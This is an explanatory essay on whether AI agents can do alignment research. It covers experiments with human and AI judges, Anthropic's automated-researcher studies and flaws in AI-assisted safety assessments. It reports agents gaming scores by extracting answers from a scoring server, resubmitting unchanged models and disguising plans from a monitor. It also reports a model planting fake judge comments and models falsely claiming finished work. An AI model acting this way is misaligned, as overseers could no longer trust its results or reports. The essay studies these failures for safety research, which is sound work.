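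Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control research, accepted this as a reasonable description of the field's limits. But he wasn't convinced that control should get less than about 20% of AI safety research effort, because stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research seemed clearly valuable. He also wanted more work on getting useful research out of AIs that aren't scheming, which he considered a separate problem. Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement, over how likely early scheming is and how hard it would be to fix, but that neither had argued it properly.

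So far the evidence fits Wentworth's prediction better, since Greenblatt blamed Claude's failures on sloppiness rather than sabotage, and UK AISI's tests found no confirmed sabotage. More capable systems could be different. Each error by a saboteur would also be more dangerous, because the saboteur could choose the flaws that reviewers are least likely to find.

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer responds to the worry about sloppy work. He accepts that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to repeat their mistakes. He proposes rewarding it instead for how well it investigates a question, for example whether it responds properly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. Graders would use questions they have no strong opinion about, such as how a student loan policy affects university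 enrolment. Developers could then withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovers the main results of later research.

Like Carlsmith's experiments with known answers, this depends on good habits carrying over to questions that people can't grade. Clymer expects them to carry over only if the AI starts out roughly as earnest as a human researcher and stays that way as its work becomes more complex. But he thinks developers should defer even to a somewhat biased AI if it reaches better conclusions than people would have.

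A commenter thought Clymer had misread his critics, who use "slop" to mean subtly bad work that is hard to distinguish from good work. When the commenter used AI for mathematics and unusual algorithms, finding and fixing its mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch. Clymer answered that a model trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, as long as human graders can find them too.

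Another commenter pointed out that AI can speed up research without people deferring to it. An AI that could do week-long machine-learning tasks could plausibly make safety work five to ten times as fast, even if it had no interesting ideas, provided it were cheap and quick enough. This avoids much of the checking problem, but a critic doubted that such tasks make up more than 90% of the path to a real solution.

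### Experiments with human judges

Researchers have begun to measure how well people judge work they couldn't do themselves. They mostly use questions with known answers, so they can tell when a judge is wrong.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could consult a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. They got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone would have got 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

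Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model supported the right answer when the participant consulted it, although it had given the wrong one before the experiment. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways.

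Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. Some of that success probably came from people relying on their own knowledge when they knew something the model didn't, and otherwise deferring to it. This strategy helps less as models learn more.

Debate gave better results in a larger study. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants started, by design, with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, and some then read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides. The debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. With a single AI adviser,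 which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

Combining several people's judgments helped further. When the researchers pooled judgments made separately and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debates to 65% after them. Letting people discuss the question with each other after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

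These gains are real, but reviewers would need to be far more accurate. If 1% of proposals were good, and reviewers passed 65% of the good ones and 35% of the bad ones, only about 2% of the proposals they accepted would be good. Alignment researchers might do better than these participants, since they would know far more about their subject and have weeks instead of minutes. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters to win by any means available. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined what happens when one side deliberately uses rhetorical tricks on human judges, and concluded that the judges' cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

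### Experiments with AI judges

People are too slow to judge everything that thousands of agents produce, so AI will do much of the reviewing. Developers may want to use an older, trusted model, but that model would usually be weaker than the one it judges.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge worked alone, the trained model learned to fool it, and the trained model's accuracy peaked and then declined. Its most common method was to add comments that appeared to come from the judge, which it did in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training.

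The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward the less convinced the judge was by the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy didn't collapse as training went on. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the gain of about two percentage points, because in research without known correct answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training.

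The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal from the first model partly offset this. In a separate test, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly. Kenton and colleagues caution that debate may work less well on questions without definite answers.

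Other results with AI judges are mixed. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small open model's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 also seemed to get worse, though that could have been chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that after debates on contested facts, AI judges with assigned personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

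Independence also matters in panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in 17% of the time when they were right and 9% of the time when they were wrong, so discussion tended to spread errors. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where outnumbered judges gave in 11% of the time when they were right and 28% of the time when they were wrong.

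Debate may only delay the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger AI. At any given gap in ability, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four contests as the AI got stronger.

### Whether human proposals would fail too

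Leike also defends relying on human review by arguing that human research, too, depends on alignment work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Otherwise, anyone who solved the problem would struggle to convince others, who could recognise the solution only by having the same idea themselves. The reviewer of Wentworth's essay agreed that this would be a strange world and doubted that we live in it.

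Some people in the 2022 discussion replied that reviewers are more likely to accept bad proposals than to reject good ones. Others pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for their ability to mislead. Reviewers of human work also rely on the author's good faith, usually without noticing. Arithmetic supports this reply, because the same weakness in reviewing can be tolerable for human proposals and ruinous for AI ones. If 30% of human proposals and 1% of AI proposals are good, and reviewers pass 90% of good work and 5% of bad work, then 89% of the human proposals they accept will be good, compared with 15% of the AI proposals.

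Whether human proposals fail too affects the added probability less than one might expect. In the earlier example, AI help raises the chance of success in middle worlds from 0.20 to 0.55, which contributes 0.123 to the added probability. Now suppose that in half of the middle worlds people can't tell good AI proposals from bad ones.

| What happens in that half of middle worlds | Success without AI help | Success with AI help | Contribution of all middle worlds to added probability |
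|---|---|---|---|
| Human proposals fail too | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Only AI proposals fail, and people disregard them | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| Only AI proposals fail, and people follow them | 0.20 | 0 | 0.026 |

Leike's argument corresponds to the first row. It shows that the plan didn't cause the failure, but AI help still adds nothing in those worlds. AI help also adds nothing in the second row, where people carry on with their own research. In the third row, it leaves people much worse off, because they follow bad AI proposals and abandon research that might have worked.

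The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether people know when they can't judge. Of the judgments that Carro and colleagues collected after debates, about the most confident quarter were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so confidence was a useful but imperfect guide. But in a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched a model's long answers online to check them became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

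## What automated alignment researchers have achieved in experiments

People's ability to judge research matters less when a program can score the results. Anthropic chose problems of this kind for two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. In both studies, the agents' methods scored higher than human researchers' methods.

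### Weak-to-strong supervision

The first study, from April, is about how people can train an AI system that knows more than they do without teaching it their own mistakes. Ideally, the system would use their feedback to infer what they want and rely on its own knowledge for the rest.

Nobody can test this on a superintelligence yet, so researchers use a small language model as a weak teacher and a larger one as a strong student. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from these labels. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets beyond its teacher:

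*PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)*

Here *T* is the teacher's score on a test, *S* is the student's score after training on the teacher's labels, and *C* is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and a student trained on correct labels scores 80%. If the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

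*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small open models, with the student about eight times the size of the teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

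Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace, and a server scored its submissions. The agents shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different but vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The agents did worse with a fixed workflow. When they could organise the work themselves, they tested ideas in small experiments before running full ones.

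Some of their methods were simple. One trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on the rest, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, and reached 0.75.

Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than proposing the methods would have. This supports the view of Leike, one of the study's authors, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But the server had already scored the methods, so the researchers only had to work out why a method succeeded and whether it involved cheating, which is much easier than judging an untested proposal.

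### How far the April result carries over

The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. The researchers spent a combined 112 hours on the problem, assuming they worked eight hours a day, which is about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked and learn about the test from every score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set essentially a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. Scores on such data tend to be too high. Limiting submissions prevented the resulting abuses only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

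The agents also tried to game the score. Some exploited patterns in the data that revealed the answers without the teacher's help. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server, or trained many nearly identical models and kept whichever scored highest by chance. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the authors tried to block them. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries produced by cheating.

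Agents differ in how readily they game their scores. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (July 2026), a study outside alignment, compares agents that wrote programs to find and separate passages in recordings of Quran recitation. One leading agent memorised the examples that determined its score, while another preferred general solutions even when they scored worse. The first agent stopped memorising once the instructions mentioned a separate test on data the agents could not see.

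Wen and colleagues ran a test of this sort themselves. They took two methods that the agents had developed on chatbot replies and, changing only the settings, applied them to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs, which was still about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programs, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor for programs.

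Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The method improved the model's score by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results had vanished in production.

One failed trial can't show that the agents' methods don't work on large models. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report its PGR was 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried at this scale. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of finding out which replies Sonnet itself preferred was too crude. Still, the study provides no evidence that the agents' methods do work on large models, and Anthropic concedes that agents tend to exploit peculiarities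 of the models and data they are given.

### Ten measurable failures

The second study, from August, gave agents a more practical job. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had them retrain small open models to fix ten known faults. These included deception, power seeking, leaking private information, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions that somebody has hidden in a document). Researchers had already built public benchmarks for such faults. The work on each fault went as follows:

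1. Four agents survey the research literature and write a summary of each relevant method.
2. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and all the results so far. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing how well it does.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.
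4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it. They then start again, for up to 48 hours or until they stop improving.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. Each method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so that an agent couldn't make a model safer by badly damaging its general abilities.

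The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every fault, the model trained with their best method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains persisted when the researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better than untrained ones in nearly all audits with Petri, an open-source tool for the kind of automated audit that Anthropic runs on Claude.

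Anthropic also ran a similar experiment on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit. The audit also covered only the ten faults, and a commercial model has to behave well in many other ways.

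### How much the benchmarks contributed

The August results are stronger evidence than the April ones because the researchers tested the methods in several ways that the agents could not optimise for. To investigate why the methods generalised, they also gave one team of agents only a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise for. That team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others, making the model worse on the second. Much of the success therefore came from the varied benchmarks that people had chosen.

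Even with varied benchmarks, better benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues ranked all the methods that had made progress and audited four of them with Petri. A judge model rated behaviour from 1 to 10, with 1 the best.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| After a method from the bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
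| After a method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| After a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| After the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues give several possible reasons. The agents may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may have been close to their limit, or behaviour may have kept improving too slowly for four methods to show it. If the first explanation is right, the agents spent much of their time raising a score that no longer measured what people cared about.

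The tests of general ability were also fairly weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week working to reduce ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version got 48 on a combined scale, but an automatic check rejected it because it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 22. Of the 73 versions that failed some check, 69 failed the refusal check. The researchers had added this check because they realised in advance that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They might not have known what to check for if the fault had been less familiar.

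Cheating was a smaller problem than in April. An AI monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). The researchers excluded these attempts, and none became a method that the study reports. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Some had imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. But the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

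*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study, stated that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and refers only to benchmarks or evaluations that the researchers specified beforehand. The last change is justified because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

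### The comparison with human researchers

For the August study, Anthropic recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour.

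The people, however, had to describe a complete method without seeing it run. The agents made about 150 attempts at each fault and learned from every result. At an even pace, they would have made at least 20 attempts in those 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining those methods.

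Reporting the best of 150 attempts also inflates the agents' score. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 3 points in either direction, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. This inflation can't explain the largest gains, and the later tests on new data guard against it, but it matters when the agents' lead over people is small.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. In Anthropic's published chart for deception, the agents close 85% of the gap and people close 20%, but the human figure is an average over the proposals of six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods had the same central idea, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally.

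Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas make good starting points. They ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. For jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests), they tried giving five agents five different human ideas. This made the search more varied at first, but the agents had converged after about 20 methods.

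The authors conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The conclusion applies to choosing a training method when each attempt takes half an hour and gets a score. The experiments don't show that agents can do without human ideas, because every search began with a survey of human research, and 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy built on one published technique.

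### Research without a score

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors from those papers to grade the results. One paper, partly by researchers at UK AISI, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differs too much from a model's training data.

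The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done very well in Anthropic's August study. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. They handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven members who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

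The research itself was poor. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had first considered, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The human authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one case, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal could exist.

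AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human authors, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. The agents usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Here the agents struggled to do good research even when they had useful criticism. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers never saw a good paper, so they might have rejected good papers too.

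Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same way. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the results are better evidence of how tasks with a score differ from tasks without one than of what the newest agents can do.

An alternative is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Some have been accepted, but Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

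### What the results mean for middle worlds

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the problem, provided the score and decided what counted as cheating. The studies are therefore most informative about middle worlds in which people know how to measure progress but can't run enough experiments in time. Agents can already do much of this experimental work cheaply and with little supervision. Anyone who claims that AI help adds nothing in middle worlds has to explain why no middle world is of this kind.

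The ten faults in the August study are less clearly problems of this kind. Researchers had already described them, built benchmarks for them and published partial remedies, so researchers would probably have made good progress on them without AI. The agents mainly saved time. If such work made up 30% of alignment research and agents reduced the time it takes to almost nothing, alignment research overall would go about 1.4 times as fast. That could be decisive if people would otherwise have narrowly run out of time, but not if they needed many times more research than they had time for.

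Weak-to-strong supervision is closer to what a middle world might need, because it is still an open problem. But computing PGR requires correct labels, and people will need these methods most for questions where they have no such labels. They would have to choose a method using questions they can score, then trust it on the others. The agents' best method did almost as well on mathematics as on chatbot replies but only half as well on programs, which nobody could have predicted from its original score.

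Like Carlsmith, Anthropic hopes to use success on problems that can be scored to make progress on problems that are harder to score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI systems to judge work such as planning a research project. The method found in the April study works on some small-scale tasks, an encouraging but very early result.

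Until then, progress depends on designing good measurements, and agents still need help with that. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines how people direct agents that create new benchmarks, and reports that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents were not good enough at identifying cheating in research. Anthropic's studies left both jobs largely to people, although AI monitors did much of the searching for cheats.

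Some failures are also hard for anyone to measure. Chen and colleagues worry about failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and about others that appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days. Researchers can test hundreds of methods when each test takes half an hour, but far fewer when each needs many long runs. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities, which developers can usually measure more quickly. There are probably more failures of this kind if alignment is hard, so the success of scored research in 2026 may overstate how much agents would help in that case.

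### An experiment with a hidden answer

A more informative experiment would use a problem that the experimenters can score, because they know the answer, but that the agents and their reviewers cannot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, or choosing tasks that experts can judge easily and having non-experts review the work.

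The experimenters might collect 100 questions from recent alignment projects, preferably including some where the obvious answer turned out to be wrong. Agents would investigate each question without internet access or a score to optimize. Reviewers who didn't know the answers would then decide which reports to accept, using as much AI help as they liked. They would also review human reports on the same questions, without being told which reports were human. The experimenters would compare the reviewers' decisions with the answers only after those decisions were final.

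Suppose that 40 of the agents' 100 reports are correct. If the reviewers accept 32 of these and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, 73% of the accepted reports are correct, so the review is useful. If they accept 32 correct reports and 48 wrong ones, only 40% are correct, the same as accepting reports at random. Comparing these results with those for the human reports would show whether the agents' mistakes are harder to notice than people's.

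Kirgis and colleagues came close to this design, since their agents had no score and the graders knew the questions extremely well. But because of that knowledge, the experiment tested only how well the agents did research, not whether someone without the answer would have recognised the papers as bad. Recognising them was probably easy in this case, but whether people can do so will become a more serious question as agents learn to write convincing papers.

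An AI company could afford the experiment. At $3,000 per question, model use would cost $300,000, and most of the remaining expense would be computing power and reviewers' time. With 60 wrong reports, researchers could measure how often reviewers accept bad work with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish useful review from guesswork. They could also repeat the test with stronger agents, or tell some agents to hide errors and see which review methods catch them.

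A good result would still leave some doubt, because the test uses questions that people have already been able to answer, and the research a middle world needs may be harder. Using non-experts as reviewers reduces this problem, since the experimenters can make the gap between the reviewers' expertise and what the task requires as wide as they like. If reviewers could still identify the correct reports when the gap was wide, that would be a much stronger reason to expect AI help to succeed in middle worlds where nobody can define a score.

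## How safety assessments built on AI research can mislead

Even if reviewers could tell good alignment papers from bad ones, someone would still have to decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to deploy. An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely the system is to be safe enough. It can be a formal risk report or one person's opinion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI argue that AI-assisted research could produce assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong, even if no AI is scheming.

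### How an error could survive until deployment

Bowkis and his co-authors are concerned with the case where people have failed to align the next system but think they have succeeded. By contrast, if people and agents can't find a way to align it, they know they have failed and can hold back. The argument has four steps.

1. A programme of AI-assisted alignment research has to end in an assessment that shows a low risk and is also calibrated. If it is calibrated, about one in a hundred systems with a 1% estimated risk will turn out to be unsafe.
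2. The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Nobody can safely let a dangerous system loose to see what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and have to judge how much these reveal. They also have to judge how all the results fit together.
3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will make systematic errors, and reviewers with the same flaws will tend to miss them.
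4. The developer then deploys the system before anyone discovers the mistake.

In other sciences, later work corrects bad judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists had time to correct this error, but an error about a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

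The fourth step is weaker for today's systems, because people have survived these systems' failures and learned from them. Assessments already rely on this kind of feedback. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it would come too late for a stronger system.

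### Why errors in AI research may be harder to spot

Research done by humans also contains undetected errors, so the argument counts against AI help only if AI makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that it will.

Training an AI to win reviewers' approval removes the errors they catch and leaves the ones they miss, as Wentworth warned. If reviewers always check a paper's statistics but rarely ask whether its test scenarios are realistic, the unrealistic scenarios will remain.

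Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. A reviewer can easily fix this after noticing it, but might never think to check the file name.

Research by AI agents is likely to have more errors in common than research by people. Two human research groups have learned from different people, but agents trained with the same reward model, a system that scores their answers during training, will inherit the same biases from it.

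The amount of research makes connections between errors harder to find. In Anthropic's August study, agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them, according to Chen and colleagues. Reviewers under pressure to keep up will also miss more.

Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people cannot follow. An AI agent might judge a system safe based on patterns it learned from vast amounts of data and cannot translate into human concepts. People would then have to accept or reject its conclusion without understanding the reasons.

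The evidence is strongest for shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. A model that graded other models overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked an answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

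People would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some are more tempting than others. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes grow more similar as models improve, and that harder questions explain little of this. Multiple-choice questions are very different from alignment research. If the trend does hold for research, using a second AI company's model as a reviewer will help less than developers might hope.

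The other four reasons are plausible but mostly untested. Current models do make misleading claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The testers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody has measured whether expert reviewers miss more errors in AI alignment research than in human research of the same difficulty.

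### Errors in single findings and in combining them

A safety assessment can be wrong because it relies on a false finding. For example, an agent might report that a new training method makes a model honest when the model has only learned to recognise honesty tests. If agents also design the measurements, a flaw in one measurement can affect every later study that uses it.

An assessment can also be wrong even when every finding is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the persona selection model, the theory that training makes a language model take on one of the many characters it has learned to imitate. The possibility that this theory is wrong may be stated in each paper. But somebody who treats the ten papers as independent will overlook that, if the theory is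 wrong, they would all be wrong together.

Connections between results are not always visible in advance. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every earlier result that depended on agents being unable to do so would become unreliable at once. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group of papers can depend on one another in ways that no single pair does.

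Suppose the next system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies each produce a favourable result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the combined odds that the system is safe are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is 0.002%.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the results look favourable whether or not the system is safe. For simplicity, suppose also that a safe system always gets favourable results. Out of 1,000 such systems:

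- 500 are safe, and all of them get ten favourable results.
- 450 are unsafe and the assumption is true. Almost none of them get ten favourable results.
- 50 are unsafe and the assumption is false. All of them get ten favourable results.

So 550 systems look safe in all ten studies, and 50 of them are unsafe. A system with this record has about a 9% chance of being unsafe, more than 5,000 times what the chance would be if the studies were independent.

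| Evidence, all of it favourable | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.002% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 9.1% |
| A hundred studies that share the assumption | 9.1% |
| Ten studies that share it, and one that does not | 3.2% |
| Ten studies that share it, after other work has cut its chance of being false to 1% | 1.0% |

Adding ninety more studies of the same kind does not reduce the risk, but adding a single study that avoids the assumption cuts it by about two thirds. This is a problem for AI-assisted research because agents make it easy to produce more studies but may be much worse at producing different ones. In the August study, 95% of the agents' methods for reducing power seeking used the same family of training techniques.

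Perfect agreement among the results can even be a warning sign. If a safe system gets a favourable result 90% of the time, it will get ten in a row only about 35% of the time. Ten favourable results in a row then make the assumption more likely to be false, and the chance that the system is unsafe rises to 19%.

The same reasoning applies to any argument that a disaster is very unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full risk is

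*P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).*

They give the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny of those in top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. A risk figure of 0.002% for a new kind of AI would imply that the assessment was far more reliable than ordinary science.

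### Two remedies and what they lack

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must become good at fuzzy tasks before anyone relies on them, and that direct human feedback can't teach them this. They consider two alternatives to such feedback.

Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task people can score, and then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem similar, and learning the first might teach the agent a lot about why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. And if people can't judge the new experiment, they won't know whether the skill carried over.

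Some people expect more training on checkable tasks to produce good judgement about everything else. They can point to writing, which language models do well even though it has no clear success criteria. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on it directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore little evidence about how they will do on tasks that people judge badly.

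The other alternative is scalable oversight, which would divide a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. But some of the smaller questions remain difficult, such as how much people can learn about the next real system from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model. Experts could disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

The other gap is in combining the answers. In a debate, an AI can break a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so that one false step is enough to defeat the argument. A safety assessment instead combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing oversight method does this well. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems have proposed drawing these dependencies as a network, but someone still has to know which dependencies to include.

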